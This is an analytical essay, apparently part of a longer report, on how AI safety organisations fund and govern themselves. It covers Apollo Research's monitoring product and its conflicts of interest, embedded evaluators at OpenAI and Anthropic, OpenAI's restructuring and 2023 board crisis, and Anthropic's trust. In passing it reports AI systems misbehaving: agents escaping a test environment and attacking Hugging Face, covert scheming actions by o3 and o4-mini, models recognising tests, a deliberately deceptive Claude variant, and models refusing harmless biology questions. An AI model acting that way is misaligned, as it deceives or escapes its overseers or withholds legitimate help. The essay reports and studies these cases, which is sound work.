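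His argument about scale also starts from Apollo's spending on computing, which was already rising. He would not be surprised if it became the largest item in the budget within a few years. He guesses that investors decide, on average, much faster than philanthropists. Speed matters when a group has shown that an automated method works and lacks only the computing power to expand it.

Finally, he answers the objection that people who care about impact should leave profitable work to others. He thinks the market would eventually produce safety companies, but years too late. The people who best understand the risks mostly work at nonprofits or AI developers, so a purely commercial firm would struggle to build good tools. It would also tend to fix failures only after they happen, which doesn't work for a failure that nobody survives.

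This last argument is in tension with the claim about transfer. If customers already wanted what makes AGI safe, someone would probably be selling it to them. If they don't want it yet, the company has to support itself by selling what they do want. Hobbhahn's answer is to sell protection against ordinary failures and use the experience to prepare for extreme ones, which again raises the danger he described in 2023.

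### Getting pulled sideways

Hobbhahn calls that danger "getting pulled sideways". A company might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, who then ask for capability tests. They may also want training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. These make the model more capable, and developers pay more for them than for safety tests. A company that sells monitors might likewise find that developers will pay more to use them for measuring what a model can do.

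He also repeats his 2023 warning about drifting from the few leading labs to ordinary businesses.

Hobbhahn worries that he would talk himself into such changes. He could reason that selling training environments would fund more safety research, or that building monitors for harmless faults would teach a team to build better monitors for dangerous ones. Either claim might be true, but a founder who needs the money is badly placed to judge. Hobbhahn thinks theoretical research and most governance work should stay in nonprofits, which don't need to find customers for it.

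One reader drew almost the opposite lesson. Successful start-ups often change direction before they find something people want, so the reader advised founders to sell whatever works, even if it does little for AGI safety. They could return to safety work a year later with more money and a larger team. This may be good advice for building a company, but it assumes that the founders will still control the company and still want to return, which Hobbhahn's 2023 comment gave reasons to doubt.

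Apollo's own product is Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents. Apollo announced in January that it would first serve companies at the forefront of building or using such agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market. That is close to the path from labs to ordinary businesses that Hobbhahn warns about. He would say this case differs because all these customers need to know what their agents are doing, so improving the tool for one group should help the others. He considers monitoring the most promising AGI safety product, but wrote in January that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

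Apollo has continued its research alongside the product. In May 2026 it was hiring for both its scheming research and its monitoring work, and in December it published a new method for studying which training pressures make undesirable traits more common in a model. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* presents research, monitoring and evaluation inside AI companies as parts of one programme. One year is too short to tell whether the product will displace Apollo's other work.

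### Selling to the companies it evaluates

An evaluator has a conflict of interest whenever the company it tests is also a customer. Suppose a developer pays Apollo $300,000 for an evaluation and $3 million a year for monitoring software. A harsh report might cost Apollo the software contract, worth ten times the evaluation fee each year, even if nobody at the developer mentions the connection. Accounting has the same problem, and since 2002 American law has barred firms that audit public companies from selling those clients many kinds of consulting.

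Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out rules to limit the conflict. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no investments or separate grants from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer cannot take part in evaluating it.

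These rules prevent a developer from buying a good result or a share of the evaluator. They don't stop the evaluator from hoping for repeat business, and that hope matters more when so few companies build the most capable models. Apollo published the rules two months before it announced the product team, and they don't address selling software to a company under evaluation. Apollo could refuse such sales, but it would then give up some of the customers Hobbhahn expects to learn most from.

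Joint research creates another conflict of interest. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reported a project in which OpenAI and Apollo trained models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. The project gave Apollo knowledge of OpenAI's methods that few outsiders have, but also a stake in the reputation of a method it might have to criticise.

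### Six evaluators inside OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Testing a finished model just before release could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore argued that outside evaluators need to work within AI companies, with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised such access at OpenAI the same month.

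The pilot announced on 16 November offers less. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They have four questions to answer:

- Does training reward subversion?
- Can tests provoke it?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
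- Would anyone be able to detect the reasoning behind it?

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the evaluators can examine relevant code and data, question versions of a model saved partway through training, and read records of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. These records include the rewards and any available written reasoning. This access covers only the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to.

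OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but not just because it is unflattering. OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

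Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three questions. Under the terms Zvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Apollo may repeat something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. If the logs for that week are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that this limits the report's conclusions. Readers would then know that a fact was missing from the report, but not how serious that fact was.

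By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

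Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has identified a particular request that OpenAI refused. It also reports that Nightingale, a safety nonprofit, thinks Apollo will probably have to say it could not reach a conclusion.

Even on Chen's account, one training run could support at most a finding about that run. It could not show whether models attempt subversion in internal use, which is one of Apollo's four questions. OpenAI may widen the access for the second report, but Apollo cannot make it do so.

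The quarrel counts in favour of Apollo's independence, because its head of research publicly criticised a company that Apollo has worked with for years and might want as a customer. But Apollo accepted much less access than it had called necessary seven weeks earlier. An evaluator without commercial ambitions might have done the same, because refusing would probably have meant seeing even less.

### METR and evaluation without fees

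METR, a nonprofit that also takes part in the OpenAI pilot, made the opposite choice about money. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It takes no payment for assessing the companies' models, although they give it a large amount of free model use.

That policy removes the fear of losing a contract, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do its work. Two of its staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first gave the investigators only two days on site and later extended this to six. METR's part of the new pilot is also narrower than the assessment it had proposed.

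METR got much better terms from Anthropic in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR may dispute a redaction publicly.

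Transluce, a nonprofit, has terms at OpenAI similar to Apollo's. It takes no payment for its six-week pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve each of Transluce's staff. Transluce adds in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. So access seems to depend far more on the developer's willingness than on the evaluator's legal form. But refusing fees does make a favourable report easier to believe. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo for the pilot.

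Donors can create conflicts too. In 2026 the blogger Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately depends on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz said he gains nothing personally from the shares. METR's website doesn't list his foundation as a supporter, though the list is incomplete. Even if the claim is true, the link is much less direct than a fee from Anthropic. However, METR's ban on donations from lab employees would not cover his money.

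METR's fundraising weakens Apollo's claim that an evaluator has to become a company to grow. Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Apollo can offer recruits shares in the company, which METR can't, but those shares would also give its researchers a financial interest in the product's sales.

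## OpenAI: a nonprofit that set up a business to pay for its research

Like Apollo, OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, announced it in December 2015 as a research group "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI (2015) explained that AI as capable as people might do enormous damage if someone built or used it badly, so the founders wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They planned to share any patents with the world and encourage researchers to publish their work.

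Musk and other donors committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. It later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power. It wanted to spend billions of dollars on computers and staff, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell. In March it created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit stayed in charge. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company.

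Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return. For the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it came to $900 million, the investor would keep it all.

The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. TechCrunch thought a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals. OpenAI answered that AGI would create far more value than it owed to investors and staff, and that it expected to offer later investors lower multiples. But in 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 600 times within ten years.

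The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's charter, a statement of its principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. A large purple box at the top of the paperwork warned them of this. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts.

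OpenAI said in the same announcement that it would focus on developing technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. Fifteen months later it began selling access to its models, and in November 2022 it launched ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion in total by 2025, and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had a claim to about 49% of the profits.

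### The five days in which the board lost

In November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They were entitled to do this without asking investors or staff, but they had to reverse the decision within five days.

1. On Friday 17 November the board announced the dismissal, having told Microsoft only shortly before. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day.
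2. Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Employees had their own reason to want this, because they had been about to sell some of their stakes in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The deal was unlikely to survive if the company fell apart.
3. On Sunday night the board appointed another chief executive, Emmett Shear. Within hours Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group, and it soon made clear that other OpenAI staff could join them.
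4. On Monday most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
5. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Microsoft then received a seat as an observer without a vote.

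No court or shareholder vote overruled the board. It could have refused to give in, but it would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Microsoft owned the computers and had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so Altman's team could have continued its work at Microsoft. In the agreements with the purple box, employees had accepted smaller payouts for the sake of the mission, but they had not agreed to stay.

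The directors also weakened their position by giving almost no explanation. Employees who cared about safety could not tell whether the dismissal was related to it. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the new board and found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety. The firm concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board in March 2024. A board that could point to a specific danger might have kept the support of more staff, so the crisis is an imperfect test of whether the nonprofit could have stopped a dangerous project.

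### What the nonprofit gave up in 2025

The crisis set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a typical public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, said the nonprofit would become a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

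OpenAI needed to satisfy two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, who supervise charities and their assets. After they intervened, OpenAI dropped the separation and announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would continue to control the business (OpenAI, 2025). The company completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025.

The caps disappeared, and everyone with a stake now owns ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that at that date the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

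Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. To illustrate how the two arrangements differ, suppose the old caps would have limited investors and staff to a combined $1 trillion.

| Total value OpenAI creates | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
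| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these figures, the foundation gains from the change if OpenAI creates less than about $1.35 trillion in value and loses if it creates more. The warrant would reduce the loss, while selling new shares to other investors would shrink the foundation's 26% stake. The founders designed the cap for the case in which AGI produced enormous wealth, and in that case the foundation would now receive much less.

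### What the nonprofit kept

The foundation owns 26% of the company but controls it through special shares, called Class N, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue other shares that can vote on directors.

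The attorneys general set several conditions that go well beyond Delaware's ordinary rules for a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation normally balance profit against the public benefit. But on safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

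This rule is strongest when everyone agrees that a decision concerns safety. Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model six weeks early because a rival is about to launch one. The directors must ignore the sales lost by waiting if they treat this as a question of safety, but they can weigh those sales as usual if they treat it as a question of timing. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on who classifies the decision.

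The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can settle some of these cases by halting a release, even when the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board but may attend every meeting of the company's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, called the committee's power and the mission-only rule "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

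The committee's remit also covers development, the stage at which the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped. It can require precautions at that stage too, but only if it learns of the danger in time.

Unlike an ordinary public benefit corporation, OpenAI answers to state attorneys general as well as its stockholders. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its special rights. OpenAI's senior managers must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year. But notice does not give an attorney general a veto, so one who objected might have to go to court. Future holders of the office may also care less than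 Bonta and Jennings did.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the two boards gives his criticism some force. When the restructuring closed, Altman and every other foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this would avoid fragmented governance, but it also left the company's directors largely supervising themselves.

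The attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He will be a non-voting observer on the company's board and serve on the safety committee. In 2017, Yudkowsky had named him as someone who might be able to supply the technical judgment a safe AGI project needed. When he joined, Christiano said he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

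OpenAI also prepared to become a listed company. In July 2026 it added two banking chief executives to its boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). One specialist in AI risk on the safety committee may know more about a dangerous model than all the other directors, but he still has to persuade his colleagues.

### Musk's lawsuit

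Musk, who had left the board in 2018 and later founded the rival xAI, sued in 2024. He argued that he had donated to a charity based on promises that Altman and Brockman later broke. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two years to bring one for unjust enrichment, alleging that the defendants had wrongly profited at his expense. Musk said he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier because he had been so close to the organisation.

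The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed those claims. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis written some months later, the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late.

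Musk said he would appeal and asked for a separate final judgment so that he could do so at once. The court had not issued one when Mondaq's analysis appeared. His competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still open then, as were OpenAI's counterclaims, and the judge had sent the whole dispute to mediation. She doubted that the competition claims could succeed in such a fiercely competitive industry.

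The remaining claims concern whether OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals such as xAI, so they will probably not settle how far a charity may turn itself into a business. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general are now the most likely to bring that question to court.

### What happened to safety work

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Because this amount was fixed, it would be only 2% of the total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold.

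The team apparently never received even that. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. In February 2026 it broke up its Mission Alignment team, less than two years after forming it.

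Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its research. OpenAI studied scheming with Apollo after closing the Superalignment team. But a separate team has a leader who can complain when it doesn't get enough computing power, as Leike did. Researchers spread across product groups have to compete with the products for time and computing power, and outsiders can't easily see how much safety work they still do.

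OpenAI also changed how it described its purpose. Its tax returns used to state the aim of building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its return for 2024 dropped both "safely" and the words about financial return. The missing "safely", which critics emphasised, is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than its broken promise of computing power. OpenAI had used a shorter formula, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, since at least 2018, and the Delaware Department of Justice still describes a mission that includes safe development.

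The safety committee grew stronger over the same period. OpenAI (2024) formed it eleven days after news broke that the Superalignment team had disbanded. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations. He left the committee that September, when Kolter became chair and it gained the power to delay releases. The attorneys general later included that power in their conditions.

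OpenAI also paused some of its own work in 2026. In August, Axios reported that the company would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use.

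These pauses delayed OpenAI's most valuable models while it was trying to catch up with a rival, so they are better evidence of commitment than a pledge that requires no sacrifice when the company makes it. But they were short, and both came after AI agents had already escaped a test environment. Safety cases could help catch such problems earlier if their reviewers can reject them. OpenAI has given outside assessors, including Apollo, access, but none of them can block a release.

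### The stock listing and the need for capital

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Brockman was more eager in November, saying he had never felt more confident in the business (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

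The delay fits Altman's explanation, but OpenAI soon had financial reasons for caution too. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, adds that OpenAI had reduced the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation. Investors still valued the company at $1.25 trillion.

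A listing would also let many more stockholders sue over how directors balance profit and mission. The mission-only rule should protect directors who delay a dangerous model, but it would protect them less if they gave up revenue for a reason a court might not regard as safety.

OpenAI defends its changes of structure by pointing to the cost of its mission. In 2019 Sutskever wrote that it could not stay at the cutting edge without a massive increase in computing power, and OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars. In 2025 Altman wrote that making its services available to all of humanity required "hundreds of billions of dollars" and might eventually require trillions, as quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. OpenAI's letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), accused the company's critics of "serious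 misconceptions" about its charitable purpose and argued that the nonprofit would grow richer as the business grew.

OpenAI is right that donations would not have been enough. The $130 million it received in donations would not pay for one leading model today, and a lab without such models would have had less influence over how others build them. The foundation has also become one of the world's richest charities. Its programmes include medical research and what it calls AI resilience, which covers technical work on reducing AI's risks. But its wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares. Because the company loses money, the foundation can spend that wealth only by selling shares or borrowing against them, and both work best when investors expect OpenAI to keep growing.

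OpenAI's costs also depend on its aims. It needs hundreds of billions of dollars because it wants to lead the AI race and serve everyone, and a lab with a narrower aim could manage with much less. OpenAI has now committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, or 15 years of revenue at the November rate. That includes some or all of the $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services it agreed to buy in the restructuring (Fortune, 2025).

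In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race that left too little time for safety, even if its investors received nothing. Those investors had agreed in writing to put OpenAI's charter first. But a company that has sold OpenAI years of computing power will expect payment whether or not OpenAI keeps competing.

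## Anthropic: selling frontier models to fund and influence safety

Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In 2021 he and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wanted a company that put safety first from the start, but they also planned to build the kind of AI that worried them. Their argument has four steps:

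1. Some safety research needs frontier models, those at or near the limit of current ability.
2. Training such models takes more capital than donors would provide.
3. Investors will keep providing capital only if the company earns revenue.
4. A company that succeeds while taking care can influence its rivals and governments.

### How well the argument holds

An experiment from 2023 shows why safety researchers might want their own frontier model. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a version of Claude that would seem like an ordinary assistant but secretly try to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to test whether standard training would remove the deception. In Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, the co-founder Jared Kaplan warns him that the deception might disappear simply because it is inefficient. Researchers could not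 answer the question with a model too weak to keep up the deception.

Researchers don't always have to build frontier models to study them. Apollo has studied OpenAI's models, and METR works inside Anthropic. But both need the developer's permission, and neither decides how the developer trains its next model. The case for owning a frontier model is therefore stronger for research on training than for tests of finished models.

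Frontier models certainly need capital. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, about 76 times what Manifund's listed funders expect to give to AI safety this year. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic still had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. He puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, or 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Safety experiments alone would cost far less, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, spends this much because it wants to lead.

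Amodei argues that revenue and safety support each other because businesses want models they can easily understand and control (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). The argument is weaker for safeguards that protect people other than the customer. Anthropic's models refuse many harmless questions about biology because the company wants to block nearly every attempt to make a biological weapon. Amodei admits that biologists joke about the restrictions and that competitors advertise their more permissive models.

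He made that admission in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner, which Zvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The reply also defends the last step of the argument, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He thinks this works much better when the company is at the frontier.

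There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced other companies' safety policies. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. Governments were also putting pressure on them at the time, so Anthropic's example may only partly explain why they did so.

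Anthropic's influence on governments has been mixed. Its commercial success gets it a hearing from legislators, but also gives it more to lose from the laws they pass. Amodei credits the company with a key role in passing SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and says Anthropic wanted a stronger version. A draft federal bill from Anthropic that later leaked would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin thought the bill would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model, and Zvi wasn't sure that it was better than no law at all. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

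### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

Anthropic was once more cautious about leading the field. In a March 2023 essay on its core views, it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public for almost a year, until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Some people understood the company to have promised more. In 2024 the writer Gwern Branwen recalled that a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 had left him with the clear impression that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but sell only its second-best ones, and wait for others to raise the standard. He wrote this after Anthropic released Claude 3, which the company said beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on common tests.

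An impression from a private conversation is much weaker evidence than a written promise, and Anthropic's public essay did not go that far. The company's lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman were already describing a different strategy in 2023, when they wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. In 2026, commenting on Calvin's list of complaints, the company said "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that this, too, could have gone better, but he stands by the strategy of staying at the frontier.

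Critics object that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Anthropic is also trying to speed up its own progress. WVXU's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports a November 2026 assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their previous rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the AI tools that Anthropic's researchers use. As Zvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centres on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

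Amodei answers that others would continue if Anthropic stopped. In a September 2026 essay he wrote that if careful companies don't build the technology, humanity loses its benefits or authoritarian governments get it first. He also wrote that building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic has "sought a middle way".

This answer is strongest for a company that is level with its rivals. If three companies would all reach some dangerous ability in June, the world gets it in June even if one of them stops. But a company that gets there in February, while the others are on course for June, brings the date forward by four months. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic's Mythos models, which it first had in February 2026, gave it a lead of several months. By his account, then, Anthropic was no longer just matching what others would have done anyway, so its defence must be that it used the lead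 well.

### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated mission is to develop AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 its founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that someone other than investors would choose most of the directors. The trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect directors but carries no right to profits.

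Morley and his co-authors, who helped design the trust, write that it could at first choose one of five directors, and would later choose two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust picked the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, the board had seven seats, and the trust had a say in filling four.

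The fourth seat is much less secure than the other three, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The trust nominates that director, but the board's nominating committee must approve the appointment and any removal. Anthropic expects its founders to control the committee.

The founders also control ordinary shareholder votes. They own a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so any four of them can decide most shareholder votes. The rules in the prospectus divide power like this:

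| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing three directors | The trust |
| Electing three other directors | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by Founder LLC |
| Filling the seventh seat | The trust nominates, and the nominating committee must agree |
| General shareholder proposals | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by Founder LLC |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board |
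| Dissolving the trust | All seven founders and a majority of the shareholder votes |

If the trustees wanted to dismiss Amodei because he was about to release a dangerous model, they would need four directors to vote for it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees could not dismiss him themselves. They can replace three directors who refuse, but if the seventh director sided with Amodei, they would need the founders' committee's agreement to remove that person. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, likewise says the trustees may be unable to remove a majority.

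The trust has a broad right to request information, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. Its trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company, which makes it hard for investors to install friendlier trustees.

The trust's members and choices suggest that it is concerned with running a company responsibly in general. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Zvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust would have difficulty passing Yudkowsky's 2017 test of whether the person who best understands the danger can stop the work.

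### Who can dissolve the trust

The 2023 rules let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-authors call this a "failsafe" that protects investors if the trustees behave badly. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. On 1 June, the day Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

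Under the rules WVXU reported at the listing, investors can no longer do this alone. All seven founders must approve, and then a majority of the voting shareholders must as well. A single founder who thinks the trust is doing its job can therefore save it. This protects the trust strongly against outside investors, but only weakly against the founders if they all agree.

Zvi concludes that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on special matters and carry no right to profits. The more stock an employee has pledged to charity, the more votes they get, and almost nothing else affects the number. Anthropic's staff now have these votes in addition to the option of threatening to leave, which OpenAI's staff used in 2023.

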